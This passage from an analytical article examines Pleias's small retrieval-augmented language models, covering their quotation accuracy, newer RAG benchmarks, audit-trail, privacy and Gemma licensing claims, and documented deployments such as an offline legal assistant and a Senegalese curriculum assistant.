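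Savkin and colleagues did not score the quotations either. Subramanian and colleagues cite Pleias-RAG's benchmark results but did not test the models themselves. Their own model, B1ade-1B, was trained only by rewarding answers similar to the reference answer. It mentioned its sources in 42.4 percent of 6,345 answers and quoted directly in 9.8 percent. They report that 494 quotations, or 38.8 percent, were accurate, but they don't give the total number of quotations. The figures would fit if the answers that quoted contained about two quotations each. Pleias trained its models specifically to quote, so they may do much better, but B1ade's results show that a small model's quotations need checking.

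### Newer models and better measures

General-purpose small models have improved since April 2025. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) compared 17 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 Russian questions, using only ordinary processors. A compressed Qwen3-8B scored 0.72 for correctness, close to GPT-5-mini, and 0.83 for faithfulness to the sources. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was almost as good and considerably faster. Pleias-RAG's models are still much smaller, but they are no longer unusual in running without a graphics chip.

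Newer benchmarks also test more of what a RAG model has to do. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues) contains 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages from private documents and the web. People labelled each passage, so researchers can see whether a model used the relevant ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 questions about invented people and situations, which no model can answer from memory. The questions cover reasoning, logic, tables, combining sources and recognizing missing evidence. None of the models tested, including commercial ones, got more than 90 percent right overall.

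*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tests refusals with a False Answer Rate, which measures how often a model answers when the sources are insufficient or contradict each other. The Carlsen answer would count as a false answer. A model that refuses every question would have a perfect rate, so the study also measures overall accuracy.

Checking whether a document supports a claim remains difficult. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this. It reached a balanced accuracy of 77.1 percent across a large benchmark, slightly better than GPT-4o's 75.9 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so by this measure the model still misjudges nearly a quarter of cases. It is also more than three times the size of Pleias-RAG-1B, so adding it would put a heavy load on the cheap hardware that Pleias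 had in mind.

Pleias has not published such measurements for its later RAG model with about 300 million parameters either. The model card gives no scores for answers, citations or refusals. It shows one answer, about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space, with two exact quotations that support it.

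## Traceability claims and documented uses

Pleias recommends its RAG models especially to organizations in regulated fields such as healthcare, finance and law, which may have to explain a decision to an inspector or a court. Langlais and colleagues argue that the models' quotations provide an audit trail connecting each answer to its sources. They also promise that organizations can control what the models read, that less private data will leak, and that the training data has known licences.

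### The audit trail

A numbered reference with a quotation lets an expert check an answer quickly, without searching through whole documents, and still make the decision. An audit requires more information. If a benefits office turns down an application in March and the applicant appeals in October, the office would need the original question, the passages the search step returned, the rules in force in March and the model version. Pleias's software library exports the reasoning and the answer as structured data, but the office's own system has to keep the rest.

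The trail also covers only what happens after the search. If the search missed an exemption in another regulation, the decision could be wrong even if every quotation were exact, and an auditor would have to repeat the search to notice. The reasoning trace doesn't remove the need for a careful reader either. In the Italian run about the Beatles, the trace and the answer name different artists, and both are wrong.

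### Control over sources

An organization chooses which documents go into the search database, and the model receives only the passages that the search retrieves. Langlais and colleagues suggest that organizations approve documents before adding them and distinguish authoritative sources from supplementary ones. In a code example for the larger model, Pleias labels a source "reliability: high". Langlais and colleagues describe no training exercise that taught the models to weigh such labels, so the application would have to act on them, for instance by withholding documents with a low rating.

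Langlais and colleagues also claim that correcting a document in the database ensures that all answers "immediately reflect" the correction. For this to happen, software must first update the search index and remove old copies of the document. The model must then follow the corrected text even where it conflicts with what it learned in training. When Savkin and colleagues altered facts in the sources given to Pleias-RAG-1B, the model did not always follow the altered text.

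### Private data

Confidential records can leak when an organization sends them to an outside AI provider, or when it trains a model on them and the model repeats them to the wrong person. An organization that runs Pleias-RAG on its own machine and keeps its records in a separate database avoids both risks. But the model is designed to copy source text word for word, so if the search step returns a colleague's medical file, the model may well quote from it. The search step therefore has to check what each user is allowed to see.

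Pleias's later RAG model comes with a small server program that works offline, and Pleias promises that "no data leaves the machine". By default, however, the server accepts questions from other devices on the same network, and Pleias doesn't mention a password in its instructions. Anyone who uses the server for sensitive documents should change that setting or put the server behind a firewall.

### Open data and Gemma

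The licence claim is strongest for the base models, because anyone can inspect Common Corpus. Each document in it carries information about the conditions for reuse, according to *Pleias 1.0* (2025) from GENCI, the French agency that allocates time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Langlais and colleagues expect clear licences to reduce the risk of copyright claims and make the models usable even in countries without a rule like US "fair use", which permits some copying without a licence. The licence information can be wrong, since someone who uploads a video under a free licence may not own everything in it.

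In the RAG models' retrieval training set, only the excerpts came from Common Corpus, although Langlais and colleagues write of their "exclusive reliance on the Common Corpus". Google's Gemma 3 generated the questions, reasoning traces and answers, and Google has not published Gemma's training data. An auditor can therefore trace an excerpt to its licence, but cannot find out which texts shaped the answer Gemma generated from it.

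Pleias has replied that its seed texts were open and that Gemma's licence permits the reuse. Co-founder Pierre-Carl Langlais, who uses the name Alexander Doria, told VentureBeat that the team chose Gemma for the traces "since the license allowed for reuse/retraining". According to the technical report, the Gemma 3 release removed "all restrictions and legal uncertainty" for the reuse of synthetic text.

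Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, in the version of 24 March 2025, support the first statement better than the second. Under these terms, Gemma's outputs are not "Model Derivatives", a category that includes modified versions of Gemma, but a model trained on those outputs can be a Model Derivative. The definition covers any model to which someone transfers patterns from Gemma's output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma", and it expressly includes training on synthetic data. This definition predates Gemma 3 and was already in the terms of April 2024.

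Whether Pleias-RAG counts as a derivative depends on what "similarly" means. Pleias trained the models to imitate reasoning and answers that a version of Gemma had written, which is a common way of transferring one model's abilities to another. In Pleias's favour, the team wanted a specialist with its own citation format, and had to fine-tune Gemma before using it to write the traces at scale. The classification matters because Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to derivatives as well as to Gemma, while the Apache 2.0 licence for Pleias's models contains no list of forbidden uses. A company that builds on Pleias-RAG therefore takes on a small legal uncertainty, although the technical report says there is none.

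A clear licence would settle whether Pleias was allowed to use Gemma's text, but it would not make the training data open to inspection, which Pleias also promises.

In December 2024, Pleias called its base models "the first fully EU AI Act compliant models". GENCI more cautiously describes the data, training and models as compatible with the Act's requirements for transparency, documentation and governance, but cites no assessment by a regulator. The Act also places duties on organizations that use AI for certain purposes, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and good documentation from Pleias can meet only some of those duties.

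### Public services and heritage collections

Pleias-RAG was trained on a lot of official language, since administrative documents supplied 38 percent of its retrieval examples. Langlais's argument about scarce chips and data protection mainly concerned private organizations, most of which he said had few graphics chips, but it also applies to many public bodies. A town hall that could run a 350-million-parameter model on an office computer would not need to buy chips or sign a contract with a cloud provider.

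This makes a reasonable case for public-sector use, but the sources document only the intention. Neither Langlais and colleagues nor GENCI names a ministry, municipality, library or archive that uses the Pleias-RAG models, and GENCI lists public administration under future applications. The nearest example is a 600-million-parameter classifier that Pleias trained for RATP, which runs the Paris metro, to detect safety problems in passengers' messages. RATP now uses it in production, but it does not answer questions from documents.

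Heritage collections had a smaller place in Pleias's plans. The team used old books mainly for their range of languages and left out the digitized newspapers that many libraries hold in large numbers. Quotation would also be difficult for a library because automatic transcription might turn "the" into "tlie". A model that copied the error would give the reader a misprint that is not on the original page, but if it silently corrected the word, it would no longer be quoting its source text exactly. The library would need to link each quotation to an image of the page.

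Pleias's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows about 1,240 recent downloads for Pleias-RAG-350M and 197 for Pleias-RAG-1B. These figures are weak evidence of who uses the models, because one organization can download a model many times or run it for years after downloading it once.

### A legal assistant for work on sexual violence

Langlais and colleagues describe only one field use. In April 2025, they wrote that Pleias-RAG models were "currently deployed as legal assistants" for field experts working with victims of wartime sexual violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ukraine. The models ran on Raspberry Pi 4 computers with 8 gigabytes of memory. GENCI's October 2025 page repeats this almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. GENCI adds that the models were in production for "a wide range of use cases" by September 2025, but gives no other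 example.

Pleias's partners confirm that an assistant exists. In November, the Mukwege Foundation (2025), which supports survivors of sexual violence in conflict, announced a chatbot that it had launched with the charity Bibliothèques Sans Frontières (Libraries Without Borders) and developed with Pleias. The chatbot is part of an online guidebook on states' duties under international law, including humanitarian law, human rights law and UN Security Council obligations. It links to the relevant parts of the guidebook.

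Bibliothèques Sans Frontières' *Innovation Serving Survivors of Sexual Violence in Conflict* (2025) describes a pilot that began in autumn 2025 in the DR Congo, Nigeria and Ukraine, with workshops in all three countries to present and test the assistant. The French foreign ministry's crisis centre supported the project, but there is no sign that the ministry uses the assistant. The charity's November 2025 leaflet, *Violences sexuelles dans les conflits*, lists the same three countries.

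These accounts do not fully match Pleias's. Neither partner mentions a Raspberry Pi or names the model, and a chatbot on a website needs an internet connection, so the offline version may be a separate installation. Pleias described the assistant as deployed about half a year before the pilot began, perhaps because it was counting an earlier trial. The intended users also differ somewhat. Bibliothèques Sans Frontières lists policymakers, lawyers, academics, NGOs, UN agencies and survivor networks, and wants to help them hold states to account, which is a different task from advising a victim on her own case. Neither partner has reported how many people used the assistant or how often its answers were right.

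A legal guidebook suits a model that quotes, because an activist writing to a government may need the exact words of a treaty and can check them against the guidebook before sending the letter. The main danger is a question just outside the guidebook's scope. If a user asks how to claim compensation in a Congolese court, the search step may return passages about compensation under international law. The model might then give related information instead of refusing, as in the Magnus Carlsen test.

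### Redline and the Senegalese curriculum

Pleias has since published an offline system with an example database of international law on the same subject. It uses Redline, the RAG model of about 300 million parameters that Pleias built on Baguettotron. Pleias quantized the model to 8 bits per parameter, which reduces the file to 328 megabytes. When a user asks a question, the server searches the database by keyword and passes the best three passages to Redline. Running on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, the model then writes its reasoning and an answer with quoted references. A developer can also bypass the search and supply passages directly, which helps show whether a wrong answer comes from the search or the model.

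Space is still limited. The default context window has 4,096 tokens, and Redline may use up to 2,048 of them for its reasoning and answer, which would leave the other half for the question and the three passages. The example database comes in English and French but not Ukrainian, and Pleias does not list Ukrainian among the languages for Pleias-RAG-1B. Ukrainian users may therefore have to work in a foreign language, unless the partners have prepared their own version.

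Pleias gives no response times for Redline. It earlier reported that its 1.2-billion-parameter model takes about 20 seconds to give a complex answer, though VentureBeat attributed that figure to the smaller model. The figure probably does not apply to a Raspberry Pi. To generate each token, a processor has to read nearly all of a model's parameters from memory, and at two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up 2.4 gigabytes. If a complex answer and its reasoning come to 500 tokens, finishing in 20 seconds means reading 60 gigabytes per second, far more than a Raspberry Pi 4 can manage. Field workers using that model would probably wait minutes. Redline requires reading about a seventh as much data per token, so it should be much faster on the same machine.

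In 2026, Pleias described its offline work in a blog post, *Local AI for knowledge work*. The newsletter mtslive, in *The Big Ones Scare Me*, quotes the company as saying it put small models on Raspberry Pi hardware "for two production use cases". One is the legal assistant, and the other answers questions about a French-language primary-school curriculum from Senegal, to help with tasks such as preparing lessons. Most of the models had fewer than 500 million parameters, and all had fewer than 2 billion. Pleias says on its website that the hardware costs less than €100. Neither mtslive's account nor Pleias's summary of the post includes response times or error rates, or indicates whether the curriculum assistant quotes its sources.

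According to mtslive, these systems store the document's text in the model's cache. In this method, called cache-augmented generation, the model processes the document once in advance, and software saves the intermediate results and reuses them for each question. There is no search step that could pick the wrong passage, but the whole document must fit into the context window, which at Redline's default setting would limit it to a few pages. A full curriculum would need either a larger window or to be split into parts, with a way to choose the right one.

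### What Pleias offers now

Pleias now presents itself mainly as a supplier of data for other companies' AI. Its website lists three products: Common Corpus; Synth, a service that generates synthetic training data; and Stratum, which turns an organization's scattered documents into structured data for AI agents. Customers can run Synth and Stratum on their own premises, and Stratum filters out personal information before data leaves the secure area. Pleias is still concerned with private documents and known sources, as it was with Pleias-RAG, but the RAG models are not among the three products.

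At the April 2025 release, Langlais told VentureBeat that RAG would "disappear in a way" once models could direct their own searches, and that Pleias wanted to build search into its models. Pleias also planned a longer context window, according to the technical report. Redline still uses a separate search program and, by default, the same 4,096-token context window.
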